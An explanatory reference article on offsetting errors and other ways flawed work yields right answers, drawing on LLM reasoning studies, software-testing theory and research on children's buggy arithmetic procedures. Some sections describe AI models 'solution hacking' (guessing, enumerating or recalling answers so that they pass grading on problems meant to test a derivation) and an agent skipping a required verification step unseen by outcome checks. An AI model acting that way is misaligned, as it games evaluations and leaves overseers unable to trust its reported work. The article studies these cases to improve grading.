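# Offsetting errors: when mistakes cancel and the final answer is still right

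## What offsetting errors are and why graders miss them

Offsetting errors are two or more mistakes in one piece of work whose effects cancel, so the result is right. For example, suppose a solver adding 47 and 38 in columns adds 7 and 8, gets 15, writes down the 5 and forgets to carry the 1. The solver then adds the tens, 4 and 3, and gets 8 instead of 7. The answer is 85, which is correct.

Forgetting the carry lowers the total by ten and taking 4 + 3 to be 8 raises it by ten, so correcting only one of the mistakes makes the answer wrong. A solver who remembers the carry but still takes 4 + 3 to be 8 gets 95, and one who adds 4 + 3 correctly but still forgets the carry gets 75.

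A grader can therefore test for offsetting errors by correcting one error, leaving the solver's other errors in place, and reworking the later steps. If a right result turns wrong, the errors were offsetting, and if it stays right, something else kept the error out of the result. This *single-repair test* is this reference's own working definition, and the studies below use other rules to sort their cases.

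Anyone who applies the test must first decide what counts as one error. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected solutions to hard physics questions from three AI models and looked for the first false step in each. One solution contained the same wrong factor in two parts of a formula. The factor was a Jacobi symbol, a quantity from number theory that here equals 1 or −1, so the two copies multiplied to 1 and dropped out. Correcting only one copy makes the answer wrong whenever the factor equals −1, while correcting the faulty rule that produced both copies keeps the answer right. So the solution has offsetting errors if each use of the rule counts as an error, but not if the faulty rule counts as a single error.

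### What a grader looks at

A language model usually writes out its working before it answers. This working is its *trace*, which many researchers call a chain of thought. An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by searching files, editing code or changing records in a database. Its *trajectory* is the longer record of its actions, tool results and messages. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, treats the two words as synonyms but separates the record from the outcome. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

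*Outcome grading* scores a piece of work only by its end product. For a question with a definite answer, a program extracts the model's final answer and compares it with the reference answer, which the makers of the benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) consider correct. The solver who forgot the carry gets the same mark for 85 as the solver who added properly. Tolerances let more wrong work pass. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) accepts numeric answers within 5% of the reference, so a formula that is 3% off also passes.

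For code, the grader is usually a test suite, which runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects, accepts a fix if the failing tests now pass and the other tests still do. A program with cancelling faults can pass every such test. Suppose a program that counts the items in an order mistakenly starts its count at one instead of zero and also stops before the last item. It returns the right count for every order with at least one item. Only an empty order exposes the faults, because the program returns one. A single fault can also corrupt a program's internal state without affecting the output, which software-testing researchers call failed error propagation.

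Agent benchmarks often check the final state of a database or file system. If an agent has to record one sale and one return of the same product but enters each twice, the stock count still ends up right, though deleting only one of the duplicates would make it wrong. Checking only the final state can also miss misconduct. A refund record looks the same whether or not the agent verified the customer's identity, so Anthropic's sample evaluation for a refund agent separately checks that the agent called the identity-verification tool.

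Evaluators still have decent reasons to grade outcomes. Comparing final answers is quick and objective, while checking the route can lead them to reject good work. Anthropic found that insisting on a fixed sequence of tool calls made tests brittle, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not expect. It says that grading the product is often better, and recommends reading transcripts to find out whether the graders work. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) distinguishes final-answer error from trace error and argues that the choice of measure depends on the purpose. A low rate of wrong answers is a fairly complete measure where users can quickly validate an answer and need nothing else, but not where they have to rely on the working. Benchmarks fit badly into this scheme because their answers are easy to check, but people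 read the scores as evidence about problems outside the benchmark.

### Five ways to a right result

Offsetting is only one of the ways in which a right result can sit on wrong work, and probably not the commonest.

An *absorbed error* is a single error whose effect a later step erases. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, give the example of a solver who finds x = −5 instead of 5 on a question that asks for |x|. In another of their examples, the solver gets a probability of 9/20 instead of 7/22, but the question asks for the numerator plus the denominator, which is 29 for both fractions. In a third, a model had to undo a geometric transformation six times but undid it only twice because it mislabelled its steps. Applying this transformation twice returns every point to where it started, so undoing it twice gives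 the same result as undoing it six times. In all these cases, correcting the error leaves the answer unchanged, so the single-repair test does not count them as offsetting errors.

An *unused error* is a mistake in a branch or remark that the result does not depend on. In *Empirical Investigation of Neural Symbolic Reasoning Strategies*, Aoki, Kudo and colleagues (2023) trained small models on chains of equations such as A = 1, B = 2 + A, C = 5 + B, D = 3 + A, and asked for C. The answer is 8, and a model that writes a wrong value for D can still reach it. In one of the physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues studied, a model made an error that changed the phase of a transmitted wave, but the question asked only for the wave's amplitude.

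A *repaired error* is one that the solver corrects before the end. The solver may correct it openly, by writing 1 + 1 = 3, then "wait", then 1 + 1 = 2, or silently. For example, one of the chains that Aoki and colleagues print contains the wrong equation B = 2 + D, then the right one, B = 2 + A, and continues without comment.

Silent repair is hard to tell from offsetting errors on paper. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) represents a model's working as a graph in which each value depends on earlier ones, and uses the term "restoration error" for a correct value produced by an incorrect computation. The 8 in the tens column of 47 + 38 fits that definition, because the written inputs are 4, 3 and no carry, which make 7. The solver may have misadded, or may have remembered the carry at the last moment and never written it down. Writing the carry in and having the solver redo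 the column would settle it, since a solver who had misadded would now get 95 and one who had remembered the carry would still get 85.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran roughly the reverse of the single-repair test. They took correct traces, planted an error in one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. On school-level word problems, the small model Gemma-2-9B-IT followed the planted error to a wrong answer in only 3.9% of cases. In 94.5%, by an AI judge's count, it reached the right answer without mentioning the error. On a harder set of reasoning tasks it followed the error 41% of the time, and the gap remained when they planted the same type of error in both sets. Jia and Mu take the cases where the model reached the right answer without mentioning the error to mean that the written step did not determine the answer. If so, an error in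 the written trace is not always an error in the model's computation, and calling it "repaired" describes only the text.

Finally, a solver can recall or guess the right answer without a valid derivation. Mang and colleagues describe a model that solves a wrong equation, gets x = −827, and writes the correct answer, x = 73, on the next line. They call such jumps "Miracle Steps" and suspect that they come from memory. When they made a model answer without any working, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely candidates for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps, compared with 63% for other flawed solutions. They note that this is a correlation, but it agrees with *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), which found silent corrections only where the question was probably in the model's training data.

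A guessed answer may contain no false statement, and then the single-repair test has nothing to repair. Ren and colleagues use the term "solution hacking" for a right answer reached by search, enumeration, guessing or working back from a candidate on a problem meant to test a derivation. Their clearest case is a solver who recalls a candidate, checks that it meets the stated conditions and never rules out other answers. Another of their examples is weaker because the model's method does justify its answer. Asked for six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product, the model took the sixth root, tested nearby odd numbers for primality and multiplied runs of primes until one matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because it bypasses the number theory that the problem was supposed to require, but the match proves the answer, since a number has only one prime factorisation.

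### What a "false positive" rate counts

Researchers usually call all these cases *false positives*, meaning work that outcome grading accepts although the reasoning, code or conduct behind it is faulty. Published rates usually combine several of the five kinds, and studies differ on what counts as an error. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, count calculation errors even where other errors may offset them, but let annotators disregard minor slips that don't affect the answer. Yeadon and colleagues record any false statement, including one the model later takes back, but do not count a missing justification as an error.

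| Kind of case | Mang and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Yeadon and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offsetting errors | counted | counted | counted | not counted |
| Absorbed error | counted | optional if minor | counted | not counted |
| Unused error | counted | optional if minor | counted | not counted |
| Repaired error | not counted if the repair is open | optional if minor | counted | not counted |
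| Recalled or guessed answer | counted | counted | only if the text contains a false statement | counted if it replaces the step under test |

Even the finer classifications do not separate offsetting errors from other flaws. Mang and colleagues sort their cases into six types, one of which, "Outcome Irrelevance", includes both the |x| example and double errors that cancel. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) uses an even broader audit prompt, which counts a solution as flawed if any step is invalid or merely unsupported, so a skipped line of algebra and a random guess both count as flaws.

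The reported rate of flawed solutions with right answers also depends on the denominator. Wang and colleagues divide by the number of answers the automatic grader marked correct. Yeadon and colleagues report 24 flawed solutions with right answers, which is 10% of all their solutions but 16% of those with right answers. A rate is therefore hard to interpret without its definition, and rates from different studies are rarely comparable.

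### Why it matters

First, offsetting errors make the score overstate ability. Ren and colleagues correct for this by crediting only answers that are right and free of hacking, which lowers GPT-5.5's score across mathematics, physics and chemistry from 48.1% to 38.0%. A fair correction depends on which cases it excludes. Excluding every trace with a false line would understate ability, because a model that catches its own slip has shown some skill, and a false side remark is weak evidence about whether the model can solve the problem.

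Offsetting errors, absorbed errors and lucky methods deserve more suspicion, because the right answer depends on features of the particular problem. Mang and colleagues mention the fraction 16/64, which a solver can reduce to 1/4 by striking out the sixes. Striking out the threes in 13/34 also gives 1/4, which is wrong. The solver from the opening example would get full marks on a benchmark that contained only 47 + 38, but would get other sums wrong if the two faults are habits. For 47 + 32, the solver would answer 89 instead of 79, because there is no forgotten carry to offset the misaddition. For 25 + 38, the solver would answer 53 instead of 63, because the carry is forgotten and there is no 4 + 3 to misadd.

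## How likely errors are to cancel

Errors cancel more often when there are fewer possible wrong values. Suppose a solver must decide whether the product of ten numbers is positive or negative. Going through the numbers one by one, the solver only has to keep track of the current sign. Misreading one number's sign makes the running sign wrong, and misreading another makes it right again. If the answer could be any of a thousand values, a second mistake would rarely undo the first.

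### Yes/no answers

Suppose the solver makes an error at each step with probability e, independently of the other steps. Let rₙ be the probability that the running sign is right after n steps. It can be right because it was right before and the solver made no error, or because it was wrong before and the solver made one. So

rₙ = (1 − e)rₙ₋₁ + e(1 − rₙ₋₁).

Subtracting 1/2 from both sides gives

rₙ − 1/2 = (1 − 2e)(rₙ₋₁ − 1/2).

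Each step therefore multiplies the distance from 1/2 by 1 − 2e. The solver starts with the right sign, so that distance is 1/2 at the beginning, and after n steps

P(right) = (1 + (1 − 2e)ⁿ)/2.

The probability of making no error in n steps is (1 − e)ⁿ, where e is the error rate per step. With ten steps and a 5% error rate, the answer is right 67.43% of the time, but the working is free of errors only 59.87% of the time. So 7.56% of all answers, or about 11% of the right ones, are right despite errors in the working. Nearly all of these contain exactly two errors. The errors offset each other in every case, because the sign is right only after an even number of misreadings, so correcting just one would make the answer wrong.

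With thirty steps, 59% of the solutions that reach the right answer contain errors. The solver is right only 52% of the time, so anyone who compares the score with a coin toss will distrust it. The same comparison would not make them distrust the 67% score after ten steps.

Researchers who model long tasks usually ignore cancellation. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) puts the probability of a right answer at (1 − e)ⁿ, assuming that the answer is right only if every step is. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to estimate how long a task a model can complete. At 95% accuracy per step, the formula's probability of success falls below one half at step 14, whereas in the sign problem the probability never falls below one half. The formula suits the 2025 paper, which counts a task as a success only if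 the model makes no mistakes, but it underestimates success on a benchmark that checks only final answers.

### Answers with many possible values

Now let the answer have m possible values, and let each error move the solver to one of the other m − 1 values with equal probability. A solver with a wrong value returns to the right one with probability e/(m − 1), so

rₙ = (1 − e)rₙ₋₁ + (e/(m − 1))(1 − rₙ₋₁).

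The value that this equation leaves unchanged is 1/m, which is also the score of a random guesser. Subtracting 1/m from both sides shows that each step multiplies the distance from 1/m by 1 − em/(m − 1). Starting from r₀ = 1, this gives

P(right) = 1/m + (1 − 1/m)(1 − em/(m − 1))ⁿ.

Setting m = 2 gives the yes/no formula again. For m = 1,000, with ten steps and a 5% error rate as before, only about 0.014% of right answers, or one in 7,000, come after an error in one or more steps. With thirty steps, the share is still only 0.21%.

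The answer format matters because the second error has to undo the first exactly. It always does when there are two possible values, but only once in 999 times when there are a thousand. The formula also implies that, as long as the solver's steps are better than random guesses, at most 1/m of all answers can be right through cancellation, however long the task is.

Dziri and colleagues derive a more general bound in which a solver with a wrong value recovers with probability at most c per step. Accuracy on long tasks then settles at no more than c/(c + e), which becomes 1/m when c = e/(m − 1). They argue that c is far smaller than e on tasks such as multiplication, so accuracy should fall towards zero. They also report that 82.3% of the right answers to multiplications of four-digit by two-digit numbers had at least one error in the working. Random cancellation can't explain that figure,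 because these products have five or six digits, which makes the ceiling on accuracy tiny. They suspect that the model had memorised many products from its training data without the intermediate steps.

### Where the assumptions fail

Real errors produce some wrong values more often than others. Someone who counts the primes below 60 may include 51, which is 3 × 17, and leave out 2, and still get the right total of 17. Counting mistakes usually add or miss one item, so two of them cancel about half the time, however large the count could be. If each of ten steps has a 5% chance of an error, and errors of +1 and −1 are equally likely, 5.9% of right answers come from work that contains errors. That is about 400 times the share if errors were spread evenly over a thousand values.

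Errors can also be less likely to cancel than the model predicts. A shopper who rounds every price down to a whole pound gets a total that is too low, and rounding more prices down only increases the error. In long addition, a wrongly handled carry shifts the total by a power of ten that depends on the column, so carry mistakes in different columns can't add up to zero. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that some AI models make a common type of carry mistake independently and with a fixed probability at each opportunity, while others do not fit this pattern. For carry mistakes of this kind, the usual formula (1 − e)ⁿ is correct even though the errors are independent.

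Another complication is that errors come in clusters. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested models on tasks that required tracking a changing state, and found an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after an error. Sinha and colleagues tested whether earlier errors cause later ones by having models keep a running sum and planting wrong answers in the earlier turns. The more wrong answers they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. "Thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, were largely unaffected.

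When errors cluster, a second error is more likely after a first, so errors have more chances to cancel. The effect is small at the rates Guo and colleagues measured. At those rates, 5.6% of right answers to a ten-step yes/no problem would contain errors, compared with 4.9% if errors were independent and had the same average rate.

A shared cause matters far more. Suppose a solver believes an inch is 2.45 centimetres, when it is 2.54, and converts lengths of 10 and 4 inches to find their ratio. The solver gets 24.5 and 9.8 centimetres, which are both wrong, but their ratio is 2.5, which is right. Correcting only the first conversion changes the ratio to 25.4/9.8, or about 2.59. Correcting the belief changes both conversions and leaves the ratio at 2.5, as with the two Jacobi symbols.

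The false conversion factor cancels out of every ratio of two lengths, so no number of ratio questions, new or repeated, would expose the mistake. An examiner has to ask for something that depends on the factor, such as one of the lengths or the difference between them. Independent errors are unlikely to keep cancelling. If a solver made two random errors in each of two problems, each with a thousand possible answers, the chance of both pairs cancelling would be about one in a million.

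### Steps that erase errors

So far, every correct step has turned a wrong value into another wrong value, so only a further error could restore the right one. But many ordinary steps can give the same result for different inputs. Squaring turns both 5 and −5 into 25, and rounding to the nearest whole number turns both 7.6 and 8.3 into 8. Steps like these can restore the right value after a single error, without a further one.

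In *Squeeziness*, Clark and Hierons (2011) developed a measure of this merging for software testers. They say two inputs collide if a program gives the same output for both. A fault that corrupts a program's internal state can stay hidden only if the wrong state collides with the right one in the code that follows.

Their measure uses entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. For a quantity X whose possible values have probabilities p(x), the entropy in bits is

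H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

If all N values are equally likely, this is log₂ N, so sixteen equally likely values have an entropy of 4 bits. *Squeeziness* is the entropy lost between input and output:

Squeeziness = H(input) − H(output).

It is zero if every input has its own output, and it grows as more inputs share outputs.

Clark and Hierons give the example of a program that should add 2 to x and then, if the result is positive, take the remainder after division by 4. The faulty version computes 3x instead of x + 2. For x = 3, the correct program gets 5 and the faulty one gets 9, but both leave a remainder of 1. For x = 4, the intermediate values are 6 and 12, with remainders 2 and 0, so the faulty program's answer is wrong.

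The difference between 3x and x + 2 is 2(x − 1), which is a multiple of 4 exactly when x is odd. The faulty program therefore gives the right output for every positive odd x and the wrong one for every positive even x, zero and every negative x. A tester who tried only 3, 7 and 11 would not find the error.

Suppose the input to the remainder step is equally likely to be any of sixteen consecutive whole numbers, so its entropy is 4 bits. Each of the four possible remainders comes from four of these inputs, so the output has an entropy of 2 bits. The squeeziness, which is the entropy lost, is therefore 2 bits. Clark and Hierons also calculate the probability that two different inputs, picked at random, collide. Here it is 1/5, because three of the other fifteen inputs share the first one's remainder.

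The actual fault is hidden more often than a random wrong value would be. For x from 1 to 16, it changes the intermediate value in fifteen cases (for x = 1, both versions give 3), and the output is still right in seven of them. This happens because the wrong value always differs from the right one by an even number, and half of all even numbers are multiples of 4. So squeeziness indicates how easily a step hides errors in general, but not how often it hides a particular fault.

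Squeeziness can also mislead when programs have different numbers of inputs. Halving a whole number and discarding any remainder merges inputs in pairs, such as 6 and 7, and loses exactly 1 bit whether there are four possible inputs or a thousand. But a random wrong input collides with the right one a third of the time with four inputs and once in 999 times with a thousand. In *Normalised Squeeziness and Failed Error Propagation*, Clark, Hierons and Patel (2019) therefore divide the loss by the entropy of the input, which gives 50% for four inputs and about 10% for a thousand. In their simulations with varying numbers of inputs, the normalised measure followed the probability of collision closely, while the original did not.

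Patel, Hierons and Clark (2022), in *An Information Theoretic Notion of Software Testability*, tested the measure on 18 real C programs with planted faults. Programs that lost a larger share of their entropy also tended to hide more of the corrupted states, with a rank correlation of about 0.77 (1 would be perfect agreement). They also give the simple example of a program that multiplies two dice rolls. It reduces 5.17 bits of entropy to 4.04, a loss of 22% compared with 50% for the remainder step, so most misread rolls would change the product.

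Evidence from real bugs fits this account. *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (Abou Assi, Trad and colleagues, 2018) compared test runs in which a bug corrupted a Java program's state but the test still passed with runs in which the test failed. In the passing runs, the path from the bug to the output was longer on average and contained more conditionals, remainders, multiplications and divisions. Most of these operations can give the same result for different inputs. For example, a conditional may only check whether a number is positive, and multiplying by zero gives zero whatever the other number is.

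### Which answer formats hide the most

The format of the final answer often acts as one more merging step. *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, 2020) takes almost the same remainder program and changes it to return only whether the result is at least zero. The input 4 used to expose the fault, but it now passes because 2 and 0 are both at least zero. Every other positive input also passes, since these remainders are never negative.

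The table applies the model to five kinds of question, each with ten steps and a 5% chance of error at each step. In every row, the working is free of errors 59.9% of the time. In the last two rows, the solver first works out one of a thousand values, and can make a single error and still get the mark.

| What the question asks for | Answers that are right | Right answers with an error in the working |
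|---|---|---|
| One of 1,000 values, errors spread evenly | 59.9% | 0.014% |
| A count, each error adding or missing one | 63.6% | 5.9% |
| A yes/no state that each error flips | 67.4% | 11% |
| One of four options, with a random guess if the computed value is wrong | 69.9% | 14% |
| Whether the computed value is in the upper or lower half of the range | 79.9% | 25% |

Errors are most likely to leave the answer right in the threshold question in the last row, because a random wrong value is on the correct side of the threshold about half the time. Small errors are even less likely to change the answer when the true value is far from the threshold.

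When answers are rounded or graded with a tolerance, errors don't have to cancel exactly. Suppose a grader accepts answers within 5% of the reference. A solver who multiplies one quantity that is 8% too large by another that is 6% too small gets a product about 1.5% too large, which passes, although either error alone would have failed.

The multiple-choice row depends on what the solver does with a wrong value. If the test writers based the incorrect options on common mistakes, the solver will often find the wrong value on the list and lose the mark. If not, a solver whose value matches no option can tell that something is wrong, and can guess or pick the nearest option.

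*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) compared the formats on identical problems and found that models scored higher on multiple choice than when they had to compute the answer. An audit for answer-key mistakes flagged 19 of the 67 problem templates, and removing the defective keys raised accuracy by 6 to 18 points for computed answers but by only 2 to 6 points for multiple choice. When the key is wrong, a model that computes correctly loses the mark, but one that picks from a list may still choose the option the key wrongly rewards, so its error and the key's error offset each other.

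In true/false and multiple-choice questions, guessing probably accounts for more of the hidden errors than near misses do. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) sorted outputs in which the final choice, the reasoning or both were wrong. On one set of true/false questions, about 96% of such outputs from the model Gemma combined a correct guess with wrong reasoning. A slightly wrong calculation still led to the right choice in only about 1% of such outputs from the models that showed this pattern. When the correct option in a multiple-choice question was "Something else", a model could get the mark with almost any wrong value. This happened in about 11% of the faulty multiple-choice outputs from GPT-4o.

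Wrong reasoning can still lead to the right answer on a free-form question if only a few answers are plausible. To make guessing harder, Yeadon and colleagues used only questions whose answers had to match the reference exactly. Of their 237 solutions, two still reached the right answer although the argument for it failed. Part of one question asked whether adding a mute to a violin's bridge raises or lowers a certain parameter. The model answered "down" because the amplitude of a resonance falls, but the question was about its frequency, which also falls. The other question asked how many values in a physical spectrum lie below 14. The model wrongly argued that two of the values, about 11.79 and 11.85, were identical, but both are below 14, so the count was still right. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, as Yeadon and colleagues point out, but both questions had few plausible answers,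 since one asked for a direction and the other for a count below a threshold.

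## Students who get right answers by wrong procedures

Children who make mistakes in arithmetic are often following a rule, and the rule often works for some problems. One common mistake in subtraction is to take the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top. A pupil who does this correctly gets 35 for 58 − 23. For 52 − 28, the same pupil takes 2 from 8 and 2 from 5, and gets 36 instead of 24.

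A systematic faulty method like this is called a *buggy procedure*. This one gives the right answer whenever no column needs borrowing, so the pupil would score 80% on a test of twenty two-digit subtractions if sixteen of them needed no borrowing. Choosing the units digits at random would expose the faulty method more often, but the pupil would still get about half the marks, because the top digit is at least as large as the bottom one in 55 of the 100 possible pairs.

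The pupil's right answers do not contain offsetting errors. Every step of 58 − 23 is correct, so there is nothing for the single-repair test to repair, and a teacher checking each line would find no mistake. The procedure is faulty because it would give wrong answers for some other numbers.

### Bugs in a network of skills

In the 1970s John Seely Brown and Richard Burton, at the research company Bolt Beranek and Newman, tried to describe students' wrong procedures precisely enough for a computer to reproduce them. Their model, BUGGY, published in a journal in 1978, represents a skill as a network of smaller procedures. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes the network for subtraction, which includes lining up the two numbers, working through the columns, deciding whether to borrow, finding a column to borrow from and recalling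 facts such as 13 − 8 = 5. For each correct sub-procedure, the network also holds an average of two or three faulty versions, called *bugs*. When the program replaces a correct sub-procedure with a bug and runs the network, it produces the answers that a pupil with that bug would write.

A small change to a procedure can be hard to recognise from the answers. A pupil who lines the numbers up on the left gets 55 for 185 − 13, because the 13 ends up under the 18. Brown and colleagues ran various bugs on the problem 15300 − 9522 and printed more than twenty different wrong answers.

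They argue that pupils are good at following procedures but often follow the wrong ones. One boy's teacher believed for much of a school year that his mistakes were random. But whenever a column added up to ten or more, he wrote down the digit he should have carried and forgot the units digit. On a word problem that required adding 2975 and 1828, he set up the sum correctly but got 3191 instead of 4803. The teacher saw only the answer and concluded that he had trouble with word problems as well.

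In another bug in their report, the pupil carries a 1 correctly but then keeps adding it in every later column, perhaps because the pupil counts carries on fingers and forgets to bend them back. For 328 + 917, the units add up to 15, so the pupil writes 5 and carries 1. The pupil correctly gets 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 in the tens, but then adds the same carry again in the hundreds, getting 3 + 9 + 1 = 13 and an answer of 1345 instead of 1245. The mistake appears only two or more columns to the left of a carry, so a pupil with this bug would get every sum of two two-digit numbers right, and a teacher who set nothing harder would not discover it.

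Brown and colleagues also turned BUGGY into a game in which teachers had to diagnose a simulated pupil. In one session the pupil's first answer was 17 + 5 = 13. The teachers tried similar problems and decided that the pupil was adding the carried digit to the units digit of the same column. Under that rule, the pupil works out 7 + 5 = 12, adds the 1 to the 2 to get 3, and leaves the 1 of 17 in front, which gives 13. But a pupil who adds up all the digits also gets 1 + 7 + 5 = 13, and both rules give 15 for 18 + 6. The teachers found out they were wrong only when they had to predict the pupil's answer to 21 + 39. Their rule gives 51, but the pupil answered 15, which is the sum of the digits.

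*Explicating the Tacit Knowledge in Teaching and Learning* (Collins, 1978) reports that Brown and Burton used BUGGY to analyse a subtraction test taken by 1,300 pupils in grades 4 to 6. About 40% of the pupils used essentially correct procedures, about 40% made systematic errors, and the remaining 20% made errors in which the program found no pattern. The table gives the three most common bugs, with Collins's example of a wrong answer for each and a similar problem on which the same bug still gives the right answer.

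| What the pupil does | Pupils out of 1,300 | Wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrows from a zero by changing it to 9, but takes nothing from the next column | 107 | 103 − 45 = 158 | 153 − 45 = 108 |
| Takes the smaller digit from the larger | 54 | 253 − 118 = 145 | 258 − 113 = 145 |
| Skips a zero when borrowing, and treats 0 − N as N | 34 | 204 − 25 = 129 | 254 − 25 = 229 |

The most common of these bugs affects only problems that require borrowing from a zero, so a test without such problems would not detect it. Collins notes that a test score is a poor measure of how many misunderstandings a pupil has. One bug in a basic step, such as finding the difference between two digits, can cause more wrong answers than several bugs in steps the pupil seldom needs.

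### Pupils with more than one bug

Burton later wrote DEBUGGY, a program that compares a pupil's answers with those that each known bug or combination of bugs would produce. VanLehn (1983) says in *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition* that researchers had used it on the work of thousands of pupils and observed 76 different subtraction bugs. Similar studies found 68 bugs in the addition of fractions and 57 in the addition and subtraction of signed numbers.

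A bug predicts more than the statement that a pupil "cannot borrow across zero". It predicts which problems the pupil will get wrong and every digit of the wrong answers. VanLehn describes a pupil who did not change a zero to 9 when borrowing across it. A pupil with this bug would answer 98 instead of 188 for 305 − 117, but would get 315 − 117 right because there is no zero to borrow across.

The same pupil had a second bug. When the two digits in a column were equal, the pupil wrote that digit instead of zero, so 34 − 14 became 24. Neither bug alone explains all the pupil's answers. Combinations like this are one reason a teacher may see only random mistakes.

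Two bugs could also hide each other. Suppose a pupil has to subtract signed numbers. The usual method is to change the subtraction to an addition and reverse the sign of the second number, so 8 − 6 becomes 8 + (−6). If the two numbers then have the same sign, the pupil should add their sizes; if not, the pupil should subtract the smaller size from the larger. Either way, the answer takes the sign of the number with the larger size.

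A pupil may forget to reverse the sign when turning a subtraction into an addition, and may also have learned the next rule backwards, subtracting sizes when the signs match and adding them when they differ. This pupil turns 8 − 6 into 8 + 6, sees two numbers with the same sign, subtracts and gets 2, which is right. A pupil with only one of these faults would get 14. Because the two offsetting errors are habits, they will cancel again whenever the first number has the larger size. For 2 − 11, however, the pupil gets 9 instead of −9, and for 8 + 6 the pupil gets 2. A test that included additions would reveal the problem at once.

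### Where the bugs come from

Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, try to explain why pupils develop these bugs and not others. They suggest that a pupil's procedure is missing a piece that the pupil never learned or has forgotten. This makes no difference until a problem requires a step the pupil believes is impossible, such as taking 1 away from a zero. Brown and VanLehn call this an *impasse*. A computer program would typically stop there, but a pupil improvises a way to carry on, which they call a *repair*. The pupil may consider several repairs and reject those that look unreasonable.

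A child who has not learned to borrow can develop the smaller-from-larger bug. In an example from Orey's *Error Patterns* (1987), the child has to work out 57 − 39, cannot take 9 from 7, and so takes 7 from 9 and gets 22.

To explain pupils' bugs well, the theory must produce all of them and none that experts consider absurd. Brown and VanLehn thought their account of repairs was adequate but acknowledged that their account of which pieces of a procedure go missing was not.

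The theory also explains how a pupil with an incomplete procedure can get a right answer by luck. VanLehn (1987), in *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning*, notes that the textbooks in the study introduced borrowing only with two-column problems, such as 65 − 19. In these problems, the next column to the left is also the leftmost column, so pupils who learn from them cannot tell which description identifies the column to borrow from. They still answer every two-column problem correctly, so neither they nor their teachers have reason to suspect a gap in the procedure.

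In a problem with three columns, such as 365 − 109, a pupil must choose how to borrow. A pupil who borrows from the next column gets the correct answer, 256. One who borrows from the leftmost column gets 166, and one who doesn't take the borrowed ten from any column gets 266. VanLehn predicted that a single pupil might switch among these repairs, and published a test on which one did. The pupil didn't take the ten from any column in three problems, borrowed from the correct column in the next two that required the choice, and borrowed from the leftmost column in seven later ones. A grader who saw only the two correct cases would conclude that the pupil knew how to borrow.

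Repairs of this kind make it hard to identify the procedure a pupil uses. In VanLehn's explanation, the gap persists while the repair can change, so the same pupil may be right today and wrong tomorrow on the same kind of problem. VanLehn found the habit of always borrowing from the leftmost column in only six of 375 pupils with bugs.

### Benny

The best-known case of a pupil who succeeded with wrong rules is Benny, a twelve-year-old whom Erlwanger interviewed for *Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (1973). In Individually Prescribed Instruction (IPI), the programme Benny followed, pupils worked through the material on their own. They took frequent tests, which a teacher's aide marked against an answer key, and moved on when they scored at least 80%. Benny had completed more units than most of the class, and his teacher considered him one of her best pupils in mathematics.

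When Benny worked with decimals, he first ignored the decimal points and calculated with whole numbers. He then gave the answer as many decimal places as the numbers in the question had in total. This rule is correct for multiplication, so he got .35 for .7 × .5 and .024 for .2 × .3 × .4. But he also used it for addition, and said that .3 + .4 was .07 and that 4 + 1.6 was 2.0.

To turn a fraction into a decimal, Benny added the numerator and the denominator and then placed a decimal point. He gave 1.5 for 5/10, 4/11 and 11/4. He knew that the method gave the same result for many different fractions, but this did not trouble him. The method does give the right answer for 9/6, which equals 1.5, because 9 and 6 add up to 15.

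A lucky choice of questions explains only part of Benny's progress. Erlwanger found that when Benny scored below 80%, he looked for a pattern in the correct answers and quickly changed his own to match. Benny agreed that finding answers was like a game and called it "a wild goose chase".

The aide also marked some correct answers wrong, which helped sustain Benny's false beliefs. The key listed only one form of each answer, so if it listed 1/2, the aide rejected 2/4. Benny knew that the two were equal, and he concluded that his other rejected answers were probably also right but in the wrong form. For example, he believed that 2 + .8 was 1.0, that 2 + 8/10 was 2 8/10, and that these were two forms of the same answer. The aide returned his work directly to him, so his teacher would have learned about these ideas only if Benny had raised them.

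Leatham and Winiecke (2014), in *The case of the Case of Benny*, traced how later researchers used the Benny study. They found 311 references to it in 253 publications, and about a quarter of the references used Benny as evidence that correct answers do not imply understanding. The study covered one boy in one programme, so it shows that even a pupil with years of good results can get correct answers without understanding, but not how often this happens.

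### Taking marks away from right answers

A teacher could refuse to give the mark for a right answer produced by a wrong rule. Tatsuoka, Birenbaum and colleagues (1980) explored this idea with signed numbers in *Psychometric Approach to Error Analysis on Response Patterns of Achievement Tests*. They called such an answer a "false correct".

To award marks in this way, they first had to work out each pupil's rule from the answers. For addition, they considered three ways to find the size of the answer: using the correct operation, always adding the sizes, or always subtracting them. They combined these with six ways to choose the sign, such as taking the sign of the larger number, taking the sign of the first number, or always writing a plus, which gave eighteen possible rules.

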